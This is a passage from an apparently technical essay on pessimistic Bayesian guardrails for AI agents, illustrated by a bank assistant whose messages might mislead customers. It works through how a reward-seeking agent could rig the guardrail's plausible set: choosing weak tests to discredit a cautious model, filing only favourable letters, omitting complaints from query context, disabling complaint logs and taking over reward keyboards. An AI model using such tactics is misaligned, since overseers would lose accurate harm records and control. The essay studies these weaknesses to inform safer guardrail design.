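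The dispute is still open. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) came to give the argument some credence because the universal prior does not include the assumption that the predictor is a computer inside the world it predicts, though he still has many reservations. Participants in the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* disagree about whether agents could understand a predictor well enough to control it with much less computing power than the predictor needs. One reader of Wyeth's post points out that no machine can run exact Solomonoff induction, so any real system would use an approximation to which the argument may not apply. But David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the Solomonoff prior is not essential to the argument. If he is right, switching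 to another prior may not be enough to avoid the problem.

### What malign models could do to a worst case

A worst-case rule gives some protection against malign models. If the true model is in the plausible set and predicts that an action will lead to disaster, a malign model that predicts the action is safe cannot outweigh it, as it might if the rule averaged the models' predictions.

Under a worst-case rule, a malign model could instead falsely predict disaster from every action except the one its simulated inhabitants want, leaving the agent only that action. That action must still pass the true model's test, so the inhabitants could only choose among actions whose true risk is below the limit.

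The more serious danger is that malign models push the true model out of the set. With α = 0.01, the ratio rule keeps at most 100 models. If 100 malign models have higher posteriors than the true one, the true model drops out and the verdict depends entirely on the models that remain. The theorem about the ratio rule excludes this outcome only for a threshold that is usually impractically small under a universal prior. If the threshold is raised to make the system useful, malign models can displace the true one.

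A malign model loses weight when it makes a misleading prediction and someone observes the result. If it gives a probability of 0.001 to an event that is nearly certain under the true model, and the event happens, its weight relative to the true model falls about a thousandfold. A model that started with a billionfold advantage could make three such predictions before its weight fell to the true model's, and one would be enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe.

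Michael Cohen's Theorem 11 requires only the true model and its zero-reward copy, so malign models cannot invalidate it, although a universal prior would push β extremely close to 1. The imitation learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda has a similar defence, because it gives each action the lowest probability that any model in its set assigns. A malign model therefore cannot make a harmful action more likely than the true model of the human allows, and can only cause more requests for help. Both defences fail if the true model drops out of the set.

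Cohen also co-authored the 2026 paper on an honest predictor, in which Bengio and colleagues respond to a related worry. They argue that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent, because conditioning on data gives it no goal. If an explanation involving such an agent came to dominate, people could find it by asking the system to explain the data. The explanation would also make the system more careful, since a posterior that correctly models a malicious agent predicts the harm that agent does.

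This last reply works well for a malicious agent who acts in the world under study, such as a fraudster who writes letters in the bank's name. Xu's agents do not act in that world but control the number a program gives as its prediction, and they can make that number small when it is the probability that an action will cause harm. The program need not represent the harm anywhere in its answers, and an explanation drawn from the same posterior could be misleading in the same way. Bengio and colleagues require each model to specify the causes of every variable, which is stricter than asking for a program that prints predictions. But they allow the model to be a program that generates those specifications, so it is unclear whether the requirement keeps simulated agents out.

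### When the true model is missing

Theorem 11 and the theorems about both threshold rules assume realizability. A small example shows what can happen without it. Suppose a message deceives one reader in ten, and the model class contains only two models, with equal priors and rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 2. After 100 readers, of whom 10 were deceived, the data are about 5 billion times as probable under the 1-in-100 model as under the 1-in-2 model, so any practical threshold drops the 1-in-2 model. The worst case is then 0.01, which is within a limit of 0.05 although the true risk is 0.10, and further data make the system more confident in the wrong answer.

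The set initially had coverage because its pessimistic model was more cautious than the truth. That model was removed as evidence accumulated because it was a worse approximation overall. When the true model is absent, Bayes' rule favours the model that best predicts the data as a whole, which may underestimate the one risk that matters.

The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticizes the 2024 harm bound of Bengio and colleagues for its realizability assumption. Verifying the assumption requires showing that the class contains a theory that models the world correctly at the level of detail relevant to harm. The post argues that for a system in the open world, this amounts to verifying that its world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. It calls the assumption and the guarantee "co-circular", but says this is not a refutation.

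The charge of circularity goes too far, because knowing that a class contains the true model is much less than knowing which model is true. A designer might have good reason to think that one of 1,024 models is correct without knowing which, and the theorem then gives a bound on the risk. A designer can also defend realizability without examining individual models, for instance by arguing that a program can express any physical process.

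That defence involves a trade-off between plausible realizability and a usable threshold. A class of three hand-written models allows a convenient threshold but makes realizability doubtful. A class of all possible programs makes realizability plausible but requires a threshold that no one can use. The post is right that realizability is hard to verify, and its objection is strongest as a point about this trade-off.

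The guarantee has a limited fallback when realizability fails, although the post also says that there is no "approximately-correct fallback". Suppose a model in the class always gives the whole sequence of observations at least 1/*K* times the probability that the truth gives it. By the argument from Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, this model's posterior never falls below δ times its prior divided by *K*. If the model is also at least as cautious as the truth about harm, a low enough threshold preserves coverage. But *K* can grow quickly. A model that may give each observation 1 per cent less probability than the truth could need a *K* of about 23,000 after 1,000 observations, so in practice the post is nearly right.

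The proofs also require a countable class, one whose members could be put in a numbered list. If the deception rate could be any number between 0 and 1, a smooth prior would give each exact rate a probability of zero. The guarantee would then not apply, because it requires the true model to have a positive prior probability.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory associated with the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, weakens the assumption by defining a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions over everything the agent will observe, instead of the usual single distribution. Such a hypothesis can be true even if it leaves most of the world undescribed.

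AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, illustrates this with a sequence of bits in which the agent can learn the rule for the even-numbered bits but does not understand the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian might model the odd bits as fair coin tosses. If one third of them are ones, that model is false, because fair coins have no chance of producing this proportion in the long run. An infra-Bayesian can use a set that contains every distribution obeying the rule for the even bits, whatever happens to the odd ones. The truth is in that set, so the agent can use the rule without a correct model of the odd bits.

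This suits an agent too small to contain an exact model of its environment. The agent can assume that the world has some simple regularities without assuming that the whole world is simple.

To evaluate a plan, the agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages over hypotheses by their weights. For the risk of a violation, a simplified version of the calculation is:

> risk = sum, over all hypotheses *H*, of weight of *H* × highest chance of a violation in *H*

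Suppose the bank's assistant gives a weight of 0.97 to the hypothesis that between 1 and 3 per cent of readers will misunderstand the message, and 0.03 to a hypothesis that allows any share from 0 to 100 per cent. The infra-Bayesian risk is 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 1, or 0.0591, so a limit of 0.05 blocks the message. A strict worst case over both hypotheses would be 1. Averaging the midpoints of the two ranges with the same weights would give 0.0344, which would allow the message. Infra-Bayesianism lies between the worst-case rule and the average, and it avoids paralysis only by giving little weight to hypotheses under which anything can happen.

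In 2025, Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on regret, the reward an agent loses while it learns, for models of this kind. Each model assigns a set of distributions to every decision, and the environment may pick from that set in the way that is worst for the agent. The bounds assume that the environment stays within one of the models, which is a weaker form of the ordinary realizability assumption. Someone has to decide which partial descriptions to include and how much weight to give each. If reality violates all of them, the actual outcome can be worse than the calculated worst case.

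### A prior that is broad and neutral

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues keeps ordinary realizability and tries to make it believable by using a broad model class. The class consists of causal models that people or machines can express in natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. Every model must have a prior above zero, and at least one must be correct. Bengio and colleagues argue that every known scientific model can be expressed this way. They also ask for an "epistemically neutral" prior, such as a description-length prior, so that the weight of a hypothesis depends on how well it explains the data and never on the consequences of using it.

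One of their requirements narrows this broad class: for every future variable, some past variable must follow exactly the same causal mechanism. The idea is that the laws of nature do not change over time. This requirement seems to exclude a model in which customers read messages in one way until Friday and then follow an entirely new law. A model with one permanent law that includes the date as a cause might still qualify. As with description length, whether the class includes a cautious model can depend on how someone writes the model.

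The paper's central theorem bounds the probability that training on a fixed dataset produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if, according to the exact Bayesian posterior, using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers. The prior thus helps determine both what the system should learn and what counts as dangerous in the theorem. If the prior gives almost no weight to a real hazard, a predictor that ignores the hazard can be classified as safe.

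Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not show whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards, and that their safety argument also assumes that the exact posterior is safe enough when used behind the guardrail. They mention that someone might engineer the prior so that the resulting posterior steers events towards harm, but leave that case out of scope.

Their formal test for neutrality cannot detect an engineered prior. They call a predictor consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under any reshuffling of future outcomes that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, and they prove that the exact Bayesian posterior always has this property. The proof also covers an engineered prior, because the permitted reshufflings are those that preserve whichever prior the designer chose. Suppose two outcomes of a message are mirror images and the data favour neither.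 Under an even prior, the test can require a predictor to treat them alike. If someone gives one of them a prior of 0.999, exchanging the two no longer preserves the prior, so the test no longer covers that exchange and the biased posterior passes. They write that the property provides neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior".

Anyone checking that a prior is neutral must therefore inspect the prior itself, including the language and the weights of the models that predict rare disasters. The data need checking too, because Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody selected the dataset to produce a particular effect once the system is in use.

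## Whether an agent can change the set through the data it gathers

An agent that acts in the world produces some of its own data, so the data can be biased even when nobody has selected them to be. The letters that the bank's assistant sends affect which replies it gets, and those replies raise or lower the posterior probability of every world model. Whether an agent has a reason to exploit this influence depends on its relation to the worst-case rule.

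In one arrangement, a reward-seeking agent proposes actions and a separate guardrail blocks some of them. Suppose the assistant is the agent and earns a point for every question it answers itself. As long as the plausible set includes model C, in which readers take "no monthly fee" as unconditional, the guardrail blocks the message about the fee and the assistant loses the point. The assistant therefore gets more reward if C leaves the set, whether or not C is true. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed a related worry among their open problems, that the agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

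In the other arrangement, as in Cohen and Hutter's design, a single agent has the worst case as its own objective, with no separate guardrail. This agent already counts the losses that C predicts, so it would gain much less from removing C.

### An honest experiment that usually removes a cautious model

A reward-seeking assistant can often get C removed from the set without lying or hiding anything. Suppose C has a posterior of 0.10 and the guardrail keeps only models with a posterior of at least 0.05. The assistant can ask a customer who has read the sentence a test question about fees. The customer will answer incorrectly with probability 0.625 if C is true, and will always answer correctly if any other model is true.

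A misunderstanding raises C's posterior to 1. A correct answer lowers it to 0.04, and C leaves the set. The total probability of a correct answer is 0.10 × 0.375 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.9375, which leaves 0.0625 for a misunderstanding. The expected posterior of C after the test is:

> 0.9375 × 0.04 + 0.0625 × 1 = 0.10

This equals the posterior before the test, as it always does under Bayes' rule. Even so, C drops out of the set 15 times in 16.

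| What the assistant does | Chance that C drops out | Chance that C drops out if C is true |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 |
| A test that always reveals the truth | 0.90 | 0 |
| The test that ends at 0.04 or 1 | 0.9375 | 0.375 |

An assistant that only wants C removed prefers the weaker test to the perfect one. The weaker test's advantage is 0.0375, all from cases where C is true and the test misses it.

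Economists have studied this situation since Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published *Bayesian Persuasion* in 2011. In its main example, a prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report the result truthfully to a judge. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty and convicts at 0.5 or above. The prosecutor picks an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates three in seven of the innocent. An incriminating result raises the probability of guilt to 0.5, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants although only 30 per cent are guilty. The judge updates correctly, but the prosecutor gains by choosing how often the evidence raises the judge's belief to the cutoff. The assistant does the same with the guardrail.

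Replacing the worst case with an average does not remove the problem, because any guardrail that turns a posterior into a yes or a no has a cutoff that an agent can aim for. If the risk of deception is 0.90 under C and 0.01 under the other models, the average before the test is 0.099, and a limit of 0.05 blocks the message. After a correct answer, the average falls to 0.0456, and the same limit allows the message.

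### How much influence the proofs allow

The supermartingale bound on the true model's posterior also limits this kind of persuasion. If C is true and has a posterior of 0.10, the chance that its posterior ever falls to 0.04 is at most 0.04 / 0.10, or 0.4. With the assistant's test, this chance is 0.375. A slightly more effective test, which leaves C's posterior either just below the 0.05 cutoff or at 1, would remove a true C with probability 0.474. The bound for falling below that cutoff is 0.5.

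Cohen and Hutter state the inequality for the worst policy an agent could follow, so it covers an assistant that runs a thousand tests, chooses each based on the result of the last, and stops as soon as C drops out. The limit applies to all these tests together, and a designer can tighten it by lowering the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.005, a true C has at most a 0.05 chance of ever dropping out, but the guardrail then keeps more of the cautious models that are false.

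The bound protects only the true model from being discredited. When the true model is missing from the class, coverage may depend on a false model that happens to be more cautious than the truth, and the bound does not limit an agent's power to discredit that model. An agent might do so with accurate data, by asking about matters that the cautious model predicts badly and that have nothing to do with harm.

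### A posterior nobody can steer and a set that an agent can

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) provides terms for this difference. It studies agents that learn their reward function while acting to maximize it. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment fixes the right reward function and the agent's observations only help it identify that function. A process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same under every policy, and *riggable* otherwise.

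In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is easier and earns a reward of 10, compared with 1 for success as a doctor. If the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, asking either parent reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask, and the process is riggable.

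In the intermediate case, each parent's answer is an independent fair coin toss. The chance of ending up as a banker is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents would disagree, no fact about the world settles which goal is right, and the child's choice of parent decides it. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that such a process can still go badly wrong. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, yet the agent gets the most reward by swapping and then losing on purpose.

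They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse holds in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough. The worst effects come from riggable processes, where an agent may choose a policy that is certain to lower its reward under every reward function it is considering, because the policy steers the learning towards a function that is easier to satisfy.

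The same definitions apply to world models. Honest Bayesian learning about which world model is true is uninfluenceable, because the truth does not depend on what the agent does. The expected posterior of C is therefore 0.10 under every policy. But the guardrail applies a cutoff to the posterior, so the chance that C is in the set depends heavily on the policy. That chance is 1 if the assistant runs no test and 0.0625 if it runs the weak one. If we treat the rule in force as what is learned, the process is riggable.

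Some changes to the set are still legitimate. A perfect test removes C with probability 0.90, and it should, because C is false in those cases and the customers deserve an answer. It is dangerous, however, to let the party that gains from C's removal choose the test.

### An agent whose own objective is the worst case

Cohen and Hutter's single agent has no such interest. At each step it looks for the plan with the highest worst-case reward, and it evaluates the entire plan using the models currently in the set. A plan to remove C therefore has to do well under C.

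Suppose a message earns 1 if the customer understands it and 0 if it deceives them, and passing the question to a colleague always earns 0.6. Under C, the message earns 0.1 on average. If the agent runs the weak test, sends the message after a correct answer, and otherwise passes the question on, it earns an average of 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.4125 under C. Passing the question on at once earns 0.6 under every model, so the agent does that. The same test is attractive to a reward-seeking assistant whose points do not depend on whether customers understand.

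The agent can still change the set by accident. It recomputes the set at every step, so if a customer's letter happens to push C below the cutoff, the agent ignores C in its next plan.

Cohen and Hutter also prove a result about more drastic interference, such as deleting complaints. They call an event "possibly instrumentally useful" if some plan that causes it has a value above zero afterward. Corollary 14 covers any event that has never happened and that a program within the limits of the model class can check for. With high probability, no such event is possibly instrumentally useful to a sufficiently pessimistic agent. They call the result fairly trivial because it follows directly from Theorem 11 and its zero-reward copy of the true model, with the same bound on the chance of failure.

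For the bank, the event could be "the assistant deletes a complaint". If this has never happened and β is high enough to keep the corresponding copy in the set, the agent expects no reward from deleting complaints, even if that would remove C and allow profitable messages later. This protection doesn't cover ordinary actions such as writing letters and asking questions, which the agent has done many times and can still use to influence its data.

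An informal appendix to the same paper applies the idea to reward tampering, also known as wireheading, in which an agent takes control of whatever delivers its reward. Suppose operators rate the agent by typing numbers on a keyboard. In one plausible world model, the reward is whatever number someone enters at that keyboard, and in another, it is how satisfied the operators are. Both models fit the record as long as the numbers the operators type reflect their satisfaction.

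Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model has a posterior of 0.5 and honest work yields a reward of 0.7 per step under both. Taking over the keyboard yields 1 per step under the keyboard model and 0.1 under the satisfaction model. An agent that averages over the models has good reason to try the takeover for one step and then keep whichever option gives more reward. If it can return to honest work, this plan is worth nearly 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 per step over a long future. A pessimistic agent evaluates the trial under the satisfaction model, where it only loses reward, and so continues honest work.

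The argument requires the satisfaction model to stay in the set. Each time an operator mistypes a rating, that model loses weight to the keyboard model. Cohen and Hutter say that people should demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones, and they do not claim to have settled the matter.

### Declining free information

In the keyboard example, the pessimistic agent refuses an experiment, and this makes it safer. Worst-case reasoning can also lead an agent to refuse information that is harmless and free. The statistician I. J. Good showed in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that an agent with a single probability distribution never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. This isn't always true for an agent that judges each option by the worst case over several distributions.

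Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and hides it. The agent can take 0.4 for certain or a bet that pays 1 if the coin shows heads. The bet is worth 0.5 under every model, so the agent takes it. Now suppose there is a second hidden coin, which shows heads in one plausible model and tails in another. A messenger offers to reveal, for free, whether the two coins match.

If they match, the fair coin shows heads under one model and tails under the other. If they do not match, the reverse is true. Either way, the worst-case value of the bet falls from 0.5 to 0, so the agent takes the 0.4. The agent also has no reason to drop either model after the message, since a match had a probability of one half under both. Statisticians call this *dilation*, because a probability of one half widens into the whole range from 0 to 1 whatever the evidence is. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed when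 it happens in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993).

An agent that foresees this will turn the messenger away, and would give up as much as 0.1 to do so. Cohen and Hutter's agent would not foresee it, because it evaluates each plan as if it would stick to that plan, and the message does no harm under the plan "listen, then bet anyway". It would listen, make a new plan, and end up with 0.4.

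A reward-seeking agent behind a guardrail has a simpler reason to avoid evidence. Once C's posterior has fallen to 0.04, the guardrail allows the message, so another test can't help the assistant but could return C to the set. The assistant therefore does best to test while C is in the set and stop once it is out. The proven limit on removing a true C covers this strategy, but it does not guarantee that C will return, because that depends on evidence the assistant now has a reason not to collect. A bank could guard against this by letting someone other than the assistant decide which tests to run and for how long.

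### Data from the mentor

In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent hands some decisions to a mentor. At each step, it randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, each with probability proportional to its posterior weight, and calculates how much reward it would get in that world by acting like that mentor. It asks the mentor to act if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive number, or if its worst-case value is zero.

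For example, suppose the sampled value is 0.8, the worst-case value is 0.3, and the random number is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. The gap is 0.5, so the agent asks with probability 0.25. A bigger gap makes a request more likely, and with no gap the agent asks only if its worst-case value is zero.

These requests produce data that the agent would never gather alone. If a model in the set predicts that the message about the fee is certain to deceive the customer, the agent avoids sending it and so never gets the evidence that could refute the model. A mentor who thinks the prediction is silly may send the message anyway. If the customer understands it, the model is refuted and removed from the set, so that model no longer blocks the message.

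The supply of such data does not last, because Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking falls to zero over time.

Because a formula determines the requests, the agent cannot choose them to suit itself. A reward-seeking assistant that chose its own requests could forward the fee message to a human colleague only for customers with large balances, for whom the sentence is true. The colleague would approve every message and no customer would complain. A guardrail that treated these customers as typical would lower C's posterior, even though every record was accurate.

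### Records that leave things out

The proof of the limit requires observations to enter the record with the probabilities the true model gives them. An agent that controls what enters the record can break this condition.

Suppose half of all readers complain if C is true, and one in ten under the other models. C starts with a posterior of 0.10, and the assistant files only letters without complaints. C's posterior falls to 0.058 after one such letter and to 0.033 after two. If C is true, the assistant only has to wait for two letters without complaints, which are practically certain to arrive if enough readers write, so the proven limit of 0.5 no longer holds.

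The letters in the file are all genuine, but it is a mistake to update on them as if the file were complete. If every world model also described the assistant's filing habits, each would predict with certainty that the next filed letter contains no complaint. The letters would then give no evidence for or against any model, and C's posterior would stay at 0.10.

The limit still holds if the agent stops early, as long as everything observed up to then is on record. It can fail if the agent acts on private knowledge, even when the agent records every result, because the proof assumes that a policy chooses actions from the recorded history alone. Suppose the assistant learns in an unrecorded phone call which customers are accountants, and then writes only to them. Even if it files every reply, the replies are more favourable than the true model of customers in general would predict, and the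 guardrail cannot correct for that.

### Tampering with how harm enters the record

A guardrail needs some record of which past actions caused harm. Bengio and colleagues describe the vulnerability this creates by splitting each state of the world into a part that shows whether harm occurred and everything else. Normally the harm score depends only on the first part. But in a few hard-to-reach states, such as one in which someone has disabled the complaints log, the score is "no harm" whatever happened. An agent that wants a "no harm" score can try to reach those states.

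Bengio and colleagues compare two theories to see how tampering affects the plausible set. In the first, the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred. In the second, it is 1 when the system records that harm has occurred. The theories agree about everything else. As long as the system records harm correctly, both theories assign the same probability to any given observation. The ratio of their posteriors therefore stays equal to the ratio of their priors, and even a flawless record does not favour the theory about actual harm.

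Suppose that theory has a posterior of 0.10 and the theory about recorded harm has 0.90. The log then fails once, recording "no harm" for a customer whom the message clearly misled. If the first theory gave this entry a probability of 0.01 and the second gave it 0.5, the first theory's posterior falls to about 0.002. The failure has discredited the theory people wanted the guardrail to use. The proven limit does not help, because it protects whichever theory generates the data, which after the failure is the theory about recorded harm.

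Bengio and colleagues are more hopeful about the time before any failure. They argue that if the threshold α of the ratio rule is low enough, then with high probability both theories stay in the set for as long as the recording has worked. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the log as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. Blocking that attempt is critical because the argument does not guarantee that the guardrail can block a second.

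The same arithmetic applies when theories disagree about what the prohibition means. Suppose two theories predict the same letters from customers, but only one counts a true but misleading sentence as deception. The ratio of their posteriors stays the same whatever experiments the agent chooses and however many letters people collect. To change it, people would need another kind of evidence, such as a statement from whoever wrote the prohibition, and a model of how that person's words relate to its meaning.

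Even when the agent can't change the ratio between the two theories' posteriors, it still has some influence over whether each passes a cutoff. If the posteriors are 0.12 and 0.06, both theories pass a cutoff of 0.05. Evidence that favours other theories about customers might reduce them to 0.08 and 0.04. The ratio is still two to one, but the stricter reading of the prohibition is now outside the set.

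### The first occurrence of an event

Theorem 11 and Corollary 14 apply only until the event in question happens. Suppose a technician switches off the complaints log for maintenance, and the agent's rewards continue as usual. The model that predicted zero reward forever once the log was switched off assigned this observation probability zero, so its posterior drops to zero and stays there. That model no longer deters the agent from switching off the log.

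A second shutdown would also be unprecedented, and the theorem can cover it as a separate event. But the program that tests for it is longer because it has to count shutdowns, so a β that was high enough for the first shutdown may be too low for the second.

The pessimistic agent has no motive to cause the first occurrence, and the theorem makes it unlikely to do so by its own action. But the theorem makes an explicit exception for the mentor, so the protection depends on the mentor's habits. A careful mentor would avoid even a harmless version of an act that the agent must never perform. A reward-seeking agent facing a guardrail with a similar set of models might have a reason to request the maintenance.

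### A fixed dataset and no reward for consequences

In their 2026 paper on an honest predictor, Bengio and colleagues respond to many of these difficulties by cutting the link between the system's outputs and its training data. They fix the dataset before training begins, and their causal models may not treat the system's answers as a cause of anything in it. People who later observe the effects of those answers may add their observations only to a larger dataset for a future training run.

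A second requirement is that neither the training objective, nor the update rule, nor the choice of which version to keep may favour a predictor because of the consequences of using its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast those consequences. Training penalises it for forecasting them differently from the exact Bayesian posterior, but not for which outcome its answers bring about. Bengio and colleagues suggest building this in with a two-part objective. The first part fits explanations to past data, and the second uses those explanations to predict the future. Corrections for errors in the second part are blocked from changing the explanations.

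In the bank's case, such a predictor would have no training incentive to remove C. If it published a forecast that made customers more predictable, the current run would not reward it for the improvement.

The design also offers some protection against doctored records, because it separates direct observations from claims that somebody made. The assistant's log entry would appear in the dataset as "the assistant recorded no complaint", with the source and date, and the predictor would have to infer whether there was a complaint. It could then weigh the theory that the assistant omits complaints against the theory that there were none.

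A toy example in the paper shows what the formal version of the requirement achieves. A number moves one step left or right at a time, and the predictor's published forecast affects the odds. A predictor steering the number towards 5 could forecast steps to the right whenever it was below 5 and steps to the left whenever it was above. Consequence-invariance excludes this, because any pull towards 5 must be matched by an equal pull towards −5. It does not exclude steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and say that the requirement on training is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour.

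The other limits matter more for a worst-case rule. Fixing the dataset fixes the posterior for only one run. If the bank retrains every month on letters that the deployed assistant helped produce, the assistant can influence the set a month later. The current training signal does not reward the predictor for this. But Bengio and colleagues allow people to combine the predictor with an untrusted agent that proposes actions and may have its own rewards. Their argument does not cover the safety of such combinations.

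An agent may not have to wait for the next run to lower the guardrail's estimate of harm. The guardrail conditions that estimate on the context of the query, which can include earlier queries, and conditioning is itself a Bayesian update. If the assistant writes the context and mentions two satisfied customers but not the two who complained, it can lower the estimate just as it could by doctoring the file. Labelling the text as the assistant's claim should help. Bengio and colleagues expect such labelling to give partial robustness, but their guarantee does not cover adversarial queries.

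A frozen dataset also excludes useful evidence. If customers begin to misread the sentence about the fee after a competitor advertises accounts with no conditions, the letters that would raise C's posterior arrive after the cutoff. Until the next run, those letters can reach the guardrail only through a query's context, which the assistant itself may write.

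## Whether an agent can change the set through the hypotheses it proposes

Evidence can only raise or lower the weight of world models that someone or something has already proposed. If the agent proposes them, it has a second way to affect the worst-case rule, which works even when the agent has no influence on the data.

### Why real systems need a proposer

The proofs assume that a system can compare the posterior of every model in the class. A computer can do this for the bank's three models, but not for the infinite class of all programs. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), a language model therefore writes a sample of programs, and their weights stand in for the full posterior. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes two alternatives. One is to narrow the class beforehand, which excludes some hypotheses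 that could be true, and the other is to draw an enormous number of samples.

The proposer is whatever produces the candidate models. When it misses a model, the worst-case risk is distorted more than the average risk. Suppose the bank's models A, B and C again have posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the proposer finds only A and B. The average risk falls from 0.0286 to 0.0108, and the error in this average cannot exceed 0.02, the posterior of the missing model. The worst-case risk falls from 0.90 with all three models to 0.02 with only A and B.

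If the system knows the true posterior of each model it finds, an incomplete search can only make the computed worst case too low. This is because the maximum over some of the plausible models cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. It is probably one reason Bengio and colleagues judged in 2024 that the ratio rule's set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

### The chance of missing the decisive model

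Let *p* be the probability that a single proposal produces the decisive model, the one whose warning would block the action. If the proposals are independent, then:

> probability that *N* proposals all miss it = (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 0.001, 1,000 proposals miss the model 37 per cent of the time, and 5,000 miss it 0.7 per cent of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to one in a million takes about 13,800 proposals.

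A proposer that draws models in proportion to their posteriors needs about 3/α draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding a model whose posterior is exactly at the cutoff α. That is about 175 draws for the three-model bank example, where α had to be below 0.017. It is about 60,000 draws for 1,024 equally likely models, where the cutoff was 0.00005, and about 300 million for a 20-bit program, where the cutoff was 0.00000001. The low thresholds that the theorems require therefore take many draws to search, in addition to being overcautious.

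It is optimistic to assume that the proposals are independent. Suppose the phrasing of the request has an even chance of steering the proposer away from C altogether, and otherwise each proposal finds C with probability 0.002. The average probability per proposal is still 0.001, but 1,000 proposals now miss C 57 per cent of the time, and 5,000 miss it 50 per cent. Further proposals hardly help, because the same phrasing affects them all. Correlation can be useful, however, if the proposer sees its earlier proposals and avoids repeating them. The method in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* gives the language model all previous hypotheses for this kind of reason.

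Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, derive a limit on how many different hypotheses a proposer produces when it concentrates on a few. If *K* hypotheses take up nearly all the probability, the average number of different hypotheses in *N* independent proposals is at most *K* plus *N* times the remaining probability. For example, if ten hypotheses account for 99.9 per cent of the probability, 1,000 proposals produce at most 11 different hypotheses on average. All of them may fit the data perfectly, so checking their quality would not reveal the lack of variety.

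### What language models leave out

Chen and colleagues measured coverage directly with puzzles that have many correct answers. In one, a language model is shown which components of a system react when an experimenter disturbs each one, and it has to propose causal diagrams that would explain the results. The researchers had listed every valid diagram beforehand, so they could count how many the model found.

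The best models found almost all the valid diagrams on the smaller puzzles. The researchers then set puzzles with 160 valid diagrams and allowed 160 attempts. Every proposal was valid, but GPT-5 found only 71 per cent of the diagrams, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72 per cent and Grok 4 58 per cent.

Chen and colleagues regard this as a failure of coverage, but two of the three models found more of the 160 diagrams than random sampling would. Drawing 160 times at random, with replacement, would find about 63 per cent of them.

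Another of their puzzles is more concerning because the omissions follow a pattern. The task was to find logical formulas that explain how offspring inherit a trait. None of seven language models found a valid formula with more than three operators, although GPT-5 found 61 per cent of the simpler ones. When Chen and colleagues asked for formulas of each level of complexity separately, Grok 4 found 17 per cent of the complex ones, but GPT-5 found only 3 per cent, and its coverage of the simple ones fell by 14 percentage points. Tripling the number of attempts on the hard version raised coverage slightly for Claude Opus 4 and lowered it for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

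This bias matters for a worst-case rule because a model that predicts a rare disaster is often an ordinary model with an extra condition added, like the zero-reward copies in Cohen and Hutter's proof. A description-length prior also gives such a model less weight, but a proposer that never writes the model down in effect gives it no weight at all.

However, GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every hypothesis that fitted real data about six yeast genes. All the language models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cover more. It was possible to measure coverage because the puzzles had finite lists of answers. Nobody has such a list of the ways a message might mislead a customer, so a bank could not compute its own proposer's coverage this way.

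### World models written as programs

Language models already write world models as computer code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this work, points out that this helps oversight because the language model only writes the program and an ordinary computer runs it, so people can inspect the program and repeat its predictions exactly. Inspection can reveal mistakes in the programs that were written, but it is much less help in finding a program that was left out.

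Most of these systems also look for one good model, whereas a worst-case rule needs a varied set. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model receives a task description and ten recorded runs, then writes candidate programs that model a world the agent can only partly observe. The system scores each program by how probable it makes the recordings, returns diagnostics to the language model so it can improve the programs, and selects one for planning. The researchers picked the ten runs by hand to cover informative parts of each task. In a guardrail, that choice would influence which dangers the candidate programs include.

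Other systems have limits that affect the risk estimate. According to *CASSANDRA* (2026), the earlier system WorldCoder refines a single program and assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Such a program can only give a violation a probability of 0 or 1. Two later systems, PoE and OneLife, produce probabilities between 0 and 1, but nobody had tested them in complex environments where chance plays a large part.

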